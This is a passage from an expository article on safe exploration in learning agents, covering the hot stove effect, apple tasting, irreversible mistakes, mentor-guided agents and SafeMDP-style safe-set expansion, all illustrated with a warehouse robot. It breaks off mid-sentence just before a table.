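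*Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) goes further and proves that, for one class of problems, probing at the start makes the worst case worse. The system starts at zero, and outside disturbances of size at most 1 act on it at each step. The controller doesn't know how strongly one state carries over into the next, and Δ measures this uncertainty. The best controller can guarantee that the state never exceeds 1 + Δ. A controller that starts with a probe of size η can guarantee no better than 1 + (1 + η)Δ, because the unknown dynamics amplify the probe before the controller can learn from it. If Δ is 3, a probe of 0.5 raises the worst case from 4 to 5.5. Every optimal controller therefore stays passive as long as the system stays at zero.

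That controller can wait and still learn what it needs, since a disturbance will soon move the system and show how it behaves. The warehouse robot, however, can't learn its 70 kg limit without lifting something heavy.

### The hot stove effect

Unlike a controller that stores a variance, a learner that keeps only a running average has no record of how uncertain its estimates are, and it can end up with a false belief. Denrell and March described this as the hot stove effect, and a small example is enough to calculate its size.

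Suppose an option's payoff follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A learner tries the option once. If the payoff is positive, the learner tries again and uses the average of the two payoffs as its estimate of the option's mean payoff. If not, the learner gives up on the option and keeps the first payoff as its estimate.

Half of all learners get a negative first payoff, which averages −0.80, and keep it. The other half get a positive one, which averages +0.80. Their second payoff averages zero, so their belief falls to +0.40 on average. The mean belief over all learners is

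½ × (−0.80) + ½ × (+0.40) = −0.20.

The true value is zero, so the learners are too pessimistic on average. The 50 per cent who gave up at once all are. Of those who tried again, half got a negative second payoff, and in half of those cases it outweighed the first. These learners add 12.5 per cent, so 62.5 per cent of all learners end up with a belief below the true value.

Each of them averaged the payoffs correctly. The bias comes from the stopping rule, because a second try corrects a lucky first result, but learners stop after an unlucky one. If the learners who gave up were shown the payoff from a second try, the average belief would be zero and half the beliefs would be too low. This is why psychologists compare people who see the outcomes they passed up with people who don't.

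The share of learners that give up grows with the number of possible tries. Suppose a learner continues as long as its average stays positive. The chance that the average has been positive after every one of n tries is C(2n, n)/4ⁿ, a standard result about random walks. This is 37.5 per cent for two tries, as above, and 17.6 per cent for ten. After a hundred possible tries, about 94 per cent of learners have given up on an option whose true value is exactly zero, and all of those learners estimate its value as below zero.

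The size of the bias depends on how much the payoffs vary. If the standard deviation is 2, the mean belief is −0.40. An option that always pays the same amount produces no bias. A learner choosing between a steady option and a variable one of equal value will therefore tend to settle on the steady one, even if it doesn't dislike risk. In this model the learning produces the caution, whereas the trolley robot was cautious from the start.

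Beyond an intermediate level, stricter caution makes learners less pessimistic on average. If they try again only after a first payoff above 1, their mean belief is −0.12. If they never try again, it is zero, because good luck goes uncorrected as well as bad. But each learner then relies on a single payoff, so its belief is too high or too low by 0.80 on average, compared with 0.56 for learners who always try twice.

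The bias also depends on the learner using the raw average of an option's payoffs as its estimate of that option's value. A learner that knows how the true values of options are spread, say in another normal distribution, and updates by Bayes' rule will treat a single bad payoff as partly bad luck. Over all the options it might meet, its estimates are too low exactly as often as they are too high, whatever rule decides when it stops trying an option. It still knows less about the options it dropped, and it may drop good ones.

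### Counting mistakes in apple tasting

Apple tasting turns one-sided feedback into a contest. An adversary presents T apples one at a time. The learner tastes or discards each, and it makes a mistake if it tastes a bad apple or discards a good one. David Helmbold and colleagues first analysed the problem, and Raman and colleagues restate their main bound. Start with an ordinary learner that hears the right answer every time, and suppose it never tastes more than M₊ bad apples or discards more than M₋ good ones. Then some learner with one-sided feedback makes, on average, at most

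M₊ + 2√(T·M₋)

mistakes, provided that one of the possible rules sorts all the apples correctly.

The square root comes from a compromise between two kinds of mistake. The new learner follows the ordinary one, except that when the advice is to discard, it tastes anyway with probability q. Over T apples this adds at most qT bad tastes. When the advice to discard is wrong, the learner throws away about 1/q good apples before it tastes one and discovers the error. It can make that discovery at most M₋ times, so it throws away at most about M₋/q good apples this way. The total, qT + M₋/q, is smallest when q is √(M₋/T), and it then equals 2√(T·M₋).

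Suppose the warehouse robot handles 10,000 crates, each weighing a whole number of kilograms, and that dropping a crate and wrongly refusing one count as equal mistakes. If the robot is always told whether it could have lifted the crate, and decides by majority vote among the limits still possible, it makes at most six mistakes, because it starts with 101 possible limits and each mistake eliminates at least half of those that remain. With one-sided feedback, M₊ and M₋ are both at most 6, so the robot should attempt about one in every 41 crates it would otherwise refuse. The bound is then 496 mistakes, nearly all of them due to one-sided feedback.

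A fully cautious robot can do far worse. If it is sure of its strength only up to 50 kg, and every crate weighs 60, it wrongly refuses all 10,000. A bold robot that tries every crate until it has dropped one as light makes at most 100 mistakes, however many crates arrive. All of them are drops. This comparison would come out differently if a drop cost a thousand times as much as a refusal. (A conservative bandit, a learner whose total earnings must stay close to those of a safe default, pays for such experiments out of what it has already earned.)

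The 100-mistake guarantee requires the number of possible limits to be finite. Raman and colleagues proved that, as T grows, the best learner's expected number of mistakes stays below a constant, grows like √T, or grows like T. With full feedback, √T growth is impossible, so it occurs only because the learner gets no feedback on what it declines.

An example of that middle pattern is a market with endlessly many kinds of apple, only one of which is good. A learner with full feedback discards everything until it hears that it has thrown away a good apple, so it makes one mistake. With one-sided feedback, the adversary can offer 100 apples of each of 100 kinds. A learner that tastes every kind may eat up to 100 bad apples, while one that skips a kind may throw away 100 good ones. If instead every kind is good except one, the learner tastes everything, makes one mistake and recognises the bad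 kind from then on. One-sided feedback therefore does the most harm when successes are rare, and it adds no mistakes in this second market.

Noise reduces the difference between full and one-sided feedback. If no rule sorts the apples perfectly, even a learner with full feedback has regret that grows like √T in the worst case. Raman and colleagues showed that one-sided feedback multiplies this regret by at most about √(ln T), which settled a question that Helmbold and colleagues had left open.

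The number of mistakes depends heavily on who chooses the order of the loads. If the robot's limit can be any real number, an adversary can keep choosing loads in the interval still in doubt, and mistakes grow in proportion to T even with full feedback. In the version that Devale and colleagues analysed in November 2026, the learner sees all n items in advance and decides which to judge next. The robot can then work upwards from the lightest crate, as it did when it was allowed only one failure, and make a single mistake, which moves this problem from the worst pattern to the best.

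Devale and colleagues found that, in their version, the number of mistakes stays constant, grows no faster than the logarithm of n, grows roughly like √n, or grows like n. In the market with one good kind, mistakes still grow roughly like √n, so choosing the order helps little when knowing about one kind of apple doesn't help predict another.

Their algorithm for the √n group can limit its mistakes without learning where it makes them. At each step it sets aside every hypothesis under which only a few of the remaining apples are good. It then tastes the apple that is good under the most surviving hypotheses, even if those are a small minority. If the apple is bad, the algorithm deletes those hypotheses. Once no hypothesis survives, it discards all the remaining apples and gets no more feedback. With 10,000 apples and the simplest kind of rule to learn, it may discard about 300 good apples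 without ever finding out. It is designed to do this because looking for them could cause more mistakes than it prevented.

### What the models share

In all three models, the learner gets information only from its own actions, and it acts less when its prospects look poor or uncertain. Neither the cautious controller nor the hot stove learner values the information an action might provide. Giving that information a value often restarts the learning, as in Case IV, and so do occasional random attempts.

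The harm differs between these models, though. The trolley robot correctly records that it is uncertain, and the fully cautious apple taster stays as uncertain as it was at the start. Only the hot stove learner ends up with a distorted belief, an estimate that is too low, and this happens only because it stores nothing but a raw average.

Graded feedback doesn't solve the problem in the first two models. The trolley robot gets an exact reading of every push, but readings from very gentle pushes are mostly noise. The hot stove learner sees the size of every payoff it collects, but not of those it never collects. A robot that could infer its strength at 60 kg from lifts at 40 kg would avoid much of the problem, but the hot stove example and the market with one good kind rule out that sort of inference. They also leave out mentors, records from identical machines and any other way to learn without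 making an attempt.

All three models also let the learner carry on after any error. A bad apple counts as one mistake, a bad payoff is averaged with the others, and a push in the wrong direction is penalised only by its squared error. This is why a little random exploration seems to do so little harm in these models. One forced attempt in every 41 refusals is reasonable for a robot that might drop a crate, but not if the crate might land on somebody.

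## When a mistake cannot be undone

Occasional forced attempts restart learning only if the agent survives them and can use what it learns. Suppose the warehouse robot faces two unmarked doors. One leads to a hall where it will earn a point at every step from then on, and the other leads to a lift shaft where it earns nothing and can never climb out. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, and no learner can do better than guess.

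To prove this, let the robot take the left door with probability p, and let T be the number of steps. If the hall is on the right, the robot's expected regret is pT, and if the hall is on the left, it is (1 − p)T. These add up to T for any p, so in at least one of the two worlds its expected regret is at least T/2. If the robot stands still, it earns nothing and its regret is T in both worlds. The robot does learn which door was which if it falls, but it can no longer use the information.

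Theorists avoid the problem by making extra assumptions. Most assume that the agent can recover from any error, because someone resets it from time to time or because it can always find its way back. Some give it knowledge in advance, such as the Martian rover's safe starting patch, and a few let it ask for help. A less obvious approach is to measure regret only from the agent's current state. A robot at the bottom of the shaft then incurs no regret, since nothing it could do there would earn more.

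### Agents that must try everything

Even that lenient standard is dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that know almost nothing about their environment except that a computer program could calculate its probabilities. Each step brings a reward between 0 and 1. A policy's value is its expected future reward, averaged with less weight on distant steps. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its policy's value approaches the best value still available from its current position.

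Their theorem applies to any event. With probability 1, either the event happens to such an agent or it becomes inaccessible, meaning that no recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some plan would have at least a fixed probability of causing it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself even if it tried. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. A robot that works near a lift shaft with a 70 kg crate in its grip would have to lose most of its abilities to be unable to wreck itself.

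The proof starts from the assumption that the robot has leaned out over the shaft ten times and will never do so again, although it often has the chance. An imaginary environment could match the real one until the eleventh attempt and then pay the maximum reward for ever. Without that attempt, the robot's experience is the same in both environments, and so is its behaviour. In the imaginary one, it repeatedly forgoes the chance of the best possible future, which breaks its guarantee. It therefore has to make the eleventh attempt, and by the same argument the twelfth, and so on. If each attempt has at least probability ε of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 per cent, that limit is 37 per cent after 100 attempts and 0.004 per cent after 1,000.

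This works only if the imaginary environment is better than the real one. Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that no course of action in the real environment has a value approaching 1, which they call the "No Heaven" assumption. An agent that already collected nearly the maximum reward forever could stop exploring and lose nothing. The assumption still allows the agent to receive the maximum reward at individual steps, even infinitely often. The asymptotically optimal agents that researchers have designed try everything even in environments where the assumption is false.

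One of those agents is Inq, which Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) described in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. The more Inq expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to explore. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of exploring falls to zero. This doesn't protect it from a mistake it can't undo, because an agent can keep exploring forever even as the probability falls. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t makes about 14 exploratory moves on average in its first million steps, but the expected number grows without limit.

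In return, Inq's predictions about every course of action, over any fixed number of steps, converge on the truth. This is the strongest guarantee in this section that an agent will learn what it can and cannot do. But the predictions are about the situation Inq is in by then, so a robot in the shaft would learn what it can do from there.

Weakening the guarantee a little doesn't help much. A second theorem covers agents that only have to approach the best value on average over time. For them, too, every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning that opportunities for it no longer take up a steady share of all steps. Such an agent may therefore escape dangers it meets more and more rarely. Neither theorem predicts when the destruction will happen.

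Neither theorem covers agents without such a guarantee. AIXI, a theoretical agent that assigns a probability to every computable environment and maximises its expected reward, may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 for ever. The agent initially assigns a probability of one half to the second action giving 0 for ever. Trying that action once at the first step raises the value of the agent's future from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another try would reduce the value of the agent's future by a tenth, for less than a 1 per cent chance of gain, so the agent never tries again. It still assigns a probability of 1/103 to the possibility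 that it is missing out on reward, so it has stopped learning without believing anything false, like the controller that turned itself off.

One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

### Committing or abstaining

An agent that can always decline without loss is better placed than the robot at the two doors. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies such an agent, which starts with a policy that already works in familiar situations. In each of T rounds, the agent sees a situation x, a point in n-dimensional space, and either commits, which means following the policy, or abstains. Abstaining gives a reward of 0. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, but across all situations there is no limit to the possible loss.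 The agent sees the reward for committing only when it commits. That reward is positive at x = 0, the most familiar situation, and changes by at most L per unit of distance, so committing at distance d from 0 can lose at most L·d.

Their Theorem 4.1 shows why such an agent needs caution. Suppose that half of all situations lie at distance 2, a quarter at distance 4, an eighth at distance 8, and so on. Each group adds 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. If the reward for committing at distance d is 1 − L·d, an agent that commits in the first round regardless of the situation has infinite expected regret from that round alone. The expected regret is still infinite if the agent commits with some fixed probability or first waits a fixed number of rounds. Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action once, so the theorem applies to them. It doesn't apply when the average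 distance is finite.

Theorem 4.2 shows that caution cannot always keep regret low. Every situation now lies at distance T, and committing there gives a reward of either 1 or 1 − L·T. An agent that never commits loses T points in the first case, and an agent that commits even once loses at least L·T − 1 points in the second. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, those losses are 1,000 points and at least 999 points. The agent cannot tell the cases apart before it first commits, so its expected regret grows in proportion to T in at least one of them. This is the Heaven or Hell problem with a single door and the option to stay outside.

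Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm succeeds. It draws a trusted region around x = 0 with radius ln T, which is about 13 for 500,000 rounds, and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cells and tracks the average payoff in each. It keeps committing in a cell until the average is further below zero than noise and variation inside the cell could explain, then abstains there permanently. Inside the region, the agent therefore accepts losses of up to about 13L in a round, but no larger, to find out where its policy fails.

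Its expected regret grows no faster than

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

leaving out constants. The second term counts situations outside the trusted region. For any fixed distribution of situations their share shrinks as T grows, so the average regret per round falls to zero. It may fall very slowly, because the number of cells multiplies with each dimension. Ignoring logarithms, halving the first term's contribution to the average takes 2^(n+2) times as many rounds, which is 8 times as many in one dimension and 4,096 times as many in ten. A crate's weight is one dimension, but its width, height and balance, the slope of the floor and the charge in the battery would add five more.

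Liaw and Plaut ran simulations in one dimension, with up to 500,000 rounds and ten runs of each algorithm. In the hardest setting, committing in situation x gave a reward of 1 − |x|, and the situations followed a Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are fairly common. A standard algorithm that ignores risk when exploring did extremely badly, while the cautious one learned to commit near zero and abstain elsewhere. When the situations followed a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare, the standard algorithm did well too. The advantage of caution depended on whether the agent encountered extreme situations.

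The cautious agent learns a good deal about its limits inside the trusted region and nothing about them outside. When situations follow a Cauchy distribution and there are 500,000 rounds, about 5 per cent of situations fall outside the region. The agent declines all of these even if its policy would work there, so it never finds out that it would. The region's boundary depends on the number of rounds rather than on the agent's ability, and good results near the boundary don't expand the region. Liaw and Plaut suggest, as an improvement, a safe set that grows after such results.

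### Asking a mentor

A robot at the two doors might also ask somebody who knows the building. Cohen and Hutter gave their pessimistic agent a mentor because pessimism discourages it from exploring by itself. At each step the agent samples one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor's behaviour from its beliefs, then calculates the value of letting that mentor act in that world. The mentor chooses the action if this value exceeds the worst-case value of the agent's own best plan by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking falls to zero.

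They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that hasn't happened before. The designers don't have to describe the event, as long as a computer could recognise it within limits of time and memory that the designers choose.

The robot's first 60 kg lift is one such event. Among the robot's hypotheses is a doomed world, identical to the real one except that the first 60 kg lift brings zero reward for ever. Until somebody lifts 60 kg, the two worlds predict exactly the same observations, so no evidence can change their relative probability. If the doomed world starts out a tenth as probable as the real one, it is still a tenth as probable after a million lifts of 50 kg. A pessimistic enough robot keeps that world among the hypotheses it plans for, and so doesn't lift 60 kg on its own initiative. The probability that it never does is at least

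1 − (1 − β) / (c·w),

where β is the robot's degree of pessimism, w is the starting probability of the real world, and c is the ratio of the doomed world's starting probability to w. With c at 0.1 and w at 0.01, a 95 per cent guarantee requires β to be 0.99995.

The theorem applies to harmless novelties as well as disasters, so the caution that keeps the robot out of the lift shaft also keeps it from discovering that it can lift 60 kg. An operator can show the robot that the lift is safe by taking control of the arm and lifting the crate, since any reward above zero afterwards disproves the hypothesis that lifting it ends all reward. But if the operator would never lift more than 50 kg, the robot probably never will either, because Cohen and Hutter show that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely ever to take an action its mentor would never take. The agent can still learn to choose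 better among the actions the mentor does take. For example, if the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice the reward, the agent comes to favour heads.

Cohen and colleagues designed a related agent, Mentee, which defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. Its deferrals become rarer over time for the same reason that Inq's exploration does. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid with hidden traps. An agent that fell into one lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than Inq, two other exploring agents and the mentor itself. The exploring agents kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred on about 7 per cent of steps.

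Agents like these have to calculate probabilities over enormous sets of hypotheses, which is rarely practical. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) relies on similarity between situations instead. In its model, the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent never sees this payoff. Its only feedback is the action the mentor would take, which it gets only when it asks.

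Their first result is that if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks for help in a share of rounds that shrinks towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Suppose the situations in a million rounds fall into 10,000 equal groups, and knowing the right action in one group doesn't help the agent in another. An agent that asks 500 questions must guess in at least 95 per cent of the groups, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. Even if a wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of getting through all million rounds without a catastrophe is less than 1 in 100,000.

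The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a class simple enough for an ordinary learner to master when errors are harmless. The agent uses such a learner to predict what the mentor would do. It looks for the past situation most similar to the current one in which the mentor, when asked, took the predicted action. If even that situation is too different, the agent asks the mentor; otherwise it takes the predicted action. It also asks at random occasionally to keep the learner up to date. The learner keeps wrong actions rare, and the similarity test limits how dangerous each one can be. As the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds in which the agent asks goes to zero, and so does the total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor.

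In 2025 Plaut and colleagues extended this from survival to reward, in environments that contain traps. They measured regret by comparing the agent's whole history with the mentor's, so a robot in the shaft loses a point for every step its mentor would have spent in the hall. They proved that regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps, T, at roughly T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is larger for more complicated environments. Ignoring constants, an agent taking a million steps would ask about 32,000 questions when n is 1, or 3 per cent of steps, and about 530,000 when n is 10, more than half. The agent does eventually become self-sufficient, but in a complicated environment this may take a very long time.

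### What an asking agent learns

The agent in these last two models stores past situations, the mentor's actions, and a weight for each policy the mentor might be following. It never estimates its own chance of success. If a robot's mentor always fetches the forklift for heavy crates, the robot can therefore meet its guarantee without learning whether its arm could lift 60 kg.

The robot measures how unfamiliar a crate is, which is a poor guide to whether it can lift the crate. An oddly shaped 40 kg crate may be unfamiliar but easy to lift. The robot can't lift a 75 kg crate, because its limit is 70 kg, but the crate may be entirely familiar if the mentor has shown it many times what to do with one. As the mentor gives more answers, more becomes familiar to the robot, but its limit stays the same.

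Mentee and the pessimistic agent learn more, because they see the consequences when the mentor acts for them. Cohen and colleagues proved that Mentee's predictions become accurate for the mentor's policy and for its own. They have no such result for actions that neither Mentee nor the mentor takes, whereas Inq's predictions become accurate for every course of action. An operator who works the robot's arm and carefully avoids dropping crates therefore doesn't show the robot where lifting fails.

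Help can also come after the mistake. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) considers states that an agent can't leave without outside help, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off the table. The paper's algorithm learns to detect and avoid such states, and calls for help if the agent enters one anyway. In simulated control tasks with unknown irreversible states, it needed less experience and fewer interventions than existing methods. Picking up the object makes the error recoverable, so the agent can learn both from staying within its limit and from exceeding it, but no one can undo the harm if the arm comes down on a bystander.

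### When the mentor is costly, absent or wrong

A warehouse with one robot can probably spare an operator to answer its questions, but Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed system can have a human supervisor as the number of systems grows. They also note that an agent may have to behave safely until help arrives. Their agent therefore works without a mentor, which means it has to give up on everything outside its trusted region.

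All the guarantees are relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor may satisfy them and still end in disaster. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe. A mentor who is safe but mediocre is less of a problem. Kosoy proved in 2019 that, in environments with finitely many states, an agent can approach the best possible reward if its mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

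Cohen and Hutter's mentor chooses actions on request and doesn't have to watch for trouble. They warn that people may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions that they would never have carried out themselves. An experienced operator might never stack crates in a way that blocks the sprinklers, yet not notice the robot starting to do so. Even with this design, Mentee's guarantee of safe exploration covers only the steps on which the mentor is in charge. On the others, Mentee may generalise badly from what it has seen and destroy itself.

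Finally, the agent has to know when to ask. The algorithm that Plaut and colleagues analysed in 2025 measures the distance between situations perfectly. This amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, which they acknowledge nobody knows how to build. The distance must also reflect danger. In their example, 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray normally carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone will wrongly treat them as alike. A competence boundary is often a jump of this kind. The robot lifts 70 kg but drops 71 kg, so if a failed lift can be catastrophic, an answer about one load is a bad guide to the other. The theorems allow for steep changes if L is large, but their bounds on regret grow in proportion to L.

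In the 2025 model, the agent also cannot learn from a narrow escape, because its only feedback is the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues leave such learning to future work, giving the example of a person who becomes more careful about food after a serious but nonfatal case of food poisoning. Cohen and colleagues draw a similar comparison with parents, who try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child might break an arm but not a neck. Children can then learn what they can do by trying, before they face dangers that allow only one attempt.

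## Conditions under which a cautious agent can map its limits

An agent can sometimes learn about a dangerous action by measuring a safe one. The warehouse robot learned nothing about its limit when it observed only whether each crate went up and had to avoid dropping any. With a strain gauge on its arm, it could measure how much strength it had to spare on every successful lift. Plenty of spare strength at 40 kg would be evidence that it could also lift 45 kg.

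*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) used this idea in an algorithm called SafeOpt. It searches for the best setting of a system, but may try only settings that keep a measured quantity above a safety threshold. One application in the paper was therapeutic spinal cord stimulation. SafeOpt can jump from any setting to any other. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adapted it for agents that have to travel between situations. This version, SafeMDP, is designed only to identify which situations are safe, not to find the best one.

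### How the safe set grows

Both algorithms begin with a safe seed, one or more states that somebody already knows to be safe. From the readings so far, SafeMDP calculates an interval for the safety reading at every state s, including those it has never visited:

μ(s) ± √β · σ(s).

Here μ(s) is the best estimate, σ(s) is its standard deviation, and β sets how cautious the agent is. The estimates come from a Gaussian process, as in the method Schreiter and colleagues designed for engines. SafeMDP keeps only the overlap between each new interval and the earlier ones, so the safe set never shrinks.

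A new state can enter the safe set only if it passes the same smoothness test that Murali and colleagues use for their rover, with L as the assumed bound on the rate of change. The agent must also be able to reach the state and return safely. A robot that can roll down a loading ramp but can't climb it therefore has to stay off the ramp, even if nothing at the bottom could harm it.

The agent then chooses its next reading from among the expanders, which are safe states where a reading at the top of the interval would add at least one new state to the safe set. It follows the shortest safe path to the expander with the widest interval, takes a reading and repeats the process. It stops when no expander's interval is wider than a chosen accuracy, e. SafeOpt uses much the same procedure without the travelling, but it also takes readings at settings that might be the best.

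### The robot with a strain gauge

Suppose the gauge shows that lifting x kg leaves a margin of (70 − x)/10 units. The margin falls by 0.1 for each extra kilogram, from 5 units at 20 kg to zero at 70 kg. The robot doesn't know this formula, but it knows that it can lift 20 kg, and its engineers have told it that the margin never changes by more than 0.2 per kilogram, which is twice the true rate. It knows each margin it measures to within e = 0.1, so it plans for a margin 0.1 lower than the true one.

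After lifting x kg, the robot can certify every load up to

x + ((70 − x)/10 − 0.1)/0.2 = x + (69 − x)/2,

which is halfway from x to 69 kg. If it always lifts the heaviest load it has certified, it makes this progress:

| Measurement | Load lifted (kg) | True margin | Heaviest load certified (kg) | Gap to 69 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.00 | 5.00 | 44.50 | 24.50 |
| 2 | 44.50 | 2.55 | 56.75 | 12.25 |
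| 3 | 56.75 | 1.33 | 62.88 | 6.13 |
| 4 | 62.88 | 0.71 | 65.94 | 3.06 |
| 5 | 65.94 | 0.41 | 67.47 | 1.53 |
| 6 | 67.47 | 0.25 | 68.23 | 0.77 |

The gap halves with each measurement and is under 1 kg after six. The robot has come within 2 kg of its true limit without dropping anything. It can't certify more than 69 kg, because at that load the margin is 0.1 and the lowest value it considers plausible is zero.

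A more cautious assumption slows the robot down but doesn't change the limit it approaches. If the engineers had assumed a rate of 1 unit per kilogram, ten times the true one, each measurement would close only a tenth of the remaining gap, and the robot would need 37 measurements to get within 1 kg of 69. With the true rate of 0.1, it could certify 69 kg after a single lift.

An assumed rate below the true one is dangerous. With 0.05, the procedure certifies every load up to 20 + 4.9/0.05 = 118 kg after the first measurement, and the robot may try to lift 100 kg next. A second measurement at 30 kg would have shown that the margin was falling at twice the assumed rate, but the procedure doesn't require the robot to take that measurement first.

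The robot also learns less about what it can't lift than about what it can. At the end it knows that it can lift 68 kg, but it hasn't shown that it can't lift 75 kg. The smoothness assumption limits how fast the margin can fall but doesn't require it to fall, so the margin could still be positive at 75 kg. However, the six measurements lie on a straight line that reaches zero at 70 kg. A robot that fits a line to them could predict its limit almost exactly while still refusing to act on that prediction. It would then have accurate beliefs about weights on both sides of its limit but lift only those below it.

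### What SafeMDP guarantees

Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeMDP never visits an unsafe state and completely explores the safely reachable set up to accuracy e. After a finite number of readings, its safe set includes every state that an agent could reach safely if it knew the readings in its safe set to within e. The set contains only states that an agent with perfect readings could reach safely. For the robot, the safe set would include everything up to 69 kg and nothing above 70 kg.

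The bound on the number of readings grows with the number of safely reachable states and with 1/e². Halving e would raise the robot's final certified load from 69 to 69.5 kg, but would at least quadruple the bound. Mapping also takes more measurements when the safety reading can change quickly from one state to the next.

The result assumes that the agent knows where each action leads and can be uncertain only about which states are safe. It also requires the safety reading to be as smooth as the model assumes and the noise in the readings to be bounded. Finally, every state in the seed must be safe and reachable from every other state in the seed.

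"Complete" also covers only what the agent can reach from its seed. Like the engine learner that couldn't get past the dangerous medium speeds, SafeMDP never finds a safe region beyond an unsafe gap unless somebody gives it a second seed there.

### A rover on a map of Mars

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in simulation on a real elevation map of Mars. They modelled the Mars Science Laboratory rover, which can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees and travel 20 metres before it can get new instructions. The map covered 120 by 70 metres in one-metre squares. One corner had a hill too steep to climb, and another had a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. The simulated rover started on fairly flat ground without knowing the terrain, and treated any climb steeper than 25 degrees as unsafe.

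In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored more than 80 per cent of the safely reachable area. It made no unsafe climb and stayed out of the crater. It left some safe ground near the rim out of its safe set because the model would have needed more data there.

Turchetta and colleagues also tested four simpler explorers. The first rover ignored the need to return and soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. The second ignored slopes, crossed the rim of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move. The third moved at random and also eventually attempted an unsafe move. The fourth obeyed all of SafeMDP's safety rules but chose the safe move it was most uncertain about, even if a reading there could not expand the safe set. It stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area in the same number of iterations. SafeMDP and the fourth rover were equally cautious, so the difference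 in what they learned came from where they chose to measure.

The guarantee doesn't strictly cover this test. The proof requires β to be at least 300·γ·ln³(t/δ), where t counts the readings, γ measures how much they could reveal and δ is the accepted risk. Even if γ were only 1, β would have to exceed 44,000 by the tenth reading for a 5 per cent risk. The researchers set β to 2, aiming for each iteration, rather than the whole run, to be safe with high probability, and showed that this could work in practice. They also had to tune the model's settings to the map for exploration to be both safe and useful.

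### Where the smoothness bound comes from

In practice, engineers rarely know L. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) describes it as difficult to tune and proposes a method that doesn't need it. The algorithm uses only the Gaussian process to judge which points are safe, and it picks the safe measurement that would reveal most about whether some other point is safe. This helps particularly when some readings are noisier than others, since an agent that simply goes where it is most uncertain may waste time on a noisy spot. The paper includes a proof that the method finds the largest region it can safely learn about. But the method still relies on an assumption about smoothness, which is built into the Gaussian process.

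Engineers could also estimate L from data. For example, they could sort many pairs of past readings into batches, calculate the steepest slope in each batch, and use extreme-value statistics to estimate the steepest slope overall. But a cautious agent's data all come from its safe set. Suppose the robot's margin follows the formula above up to 60 kg, then falls by 0.5 per kilogram because a joint starts to slip, making its true limit 62 kg. The first three measurements would be the same as before, and all would fit a slope of 0.1, half the assumed maximum. The robot would then certify 62.88 kg, lift it and fail.

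So the robot can map its limit safely only if it already knows something about what happens beyond it. It can't test that knowledge by experience without taking the risk the knowledge was meant to remove.

### Why expansion stops

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) studies agents that don't know where their actions lead. The agent's model lists every next state that the agent can't rule out for each action in each state. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs that keeps the agent safe even in the worst case, because every next state listed for those pairs is allowed and offers another action in the zone.

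Yang and colleagues' method alternates between finding the largest feasible zone under the current model and using data from inside that zone to shorten the model's lists. Shorter lists permit a larger zone, which supplies more data. They proved that the zone never shrinks and the model never gets less certain. The process reaches what the paper calls an equilibrium when neither changes any more. More information leads to less caution here, which is the reverse of the suspected loop between caution and ignorance.

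They also proved that the zone can't grow unless the agent can infer something about the outside from data collected inside. If the zone is already the largest one the model permits, then any proposed extension contains an action that might lead out of the extended zone. To extend the zone, the agent has to rule out that an action it has never taken would lead out. All its data come from other actions, so it needs an assumption, such as smoothness, that relates those actions to the new one.

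Yang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated object that moves along a line. The agent can change the object's speed by up to 2 units per step and must keep its position and speed within fixed limits. They varied the assumed smoothness bound, whose true value was 1.73. The last two columns of the table show how many wrong next states the model still considered possible for each state-action pair, on average:

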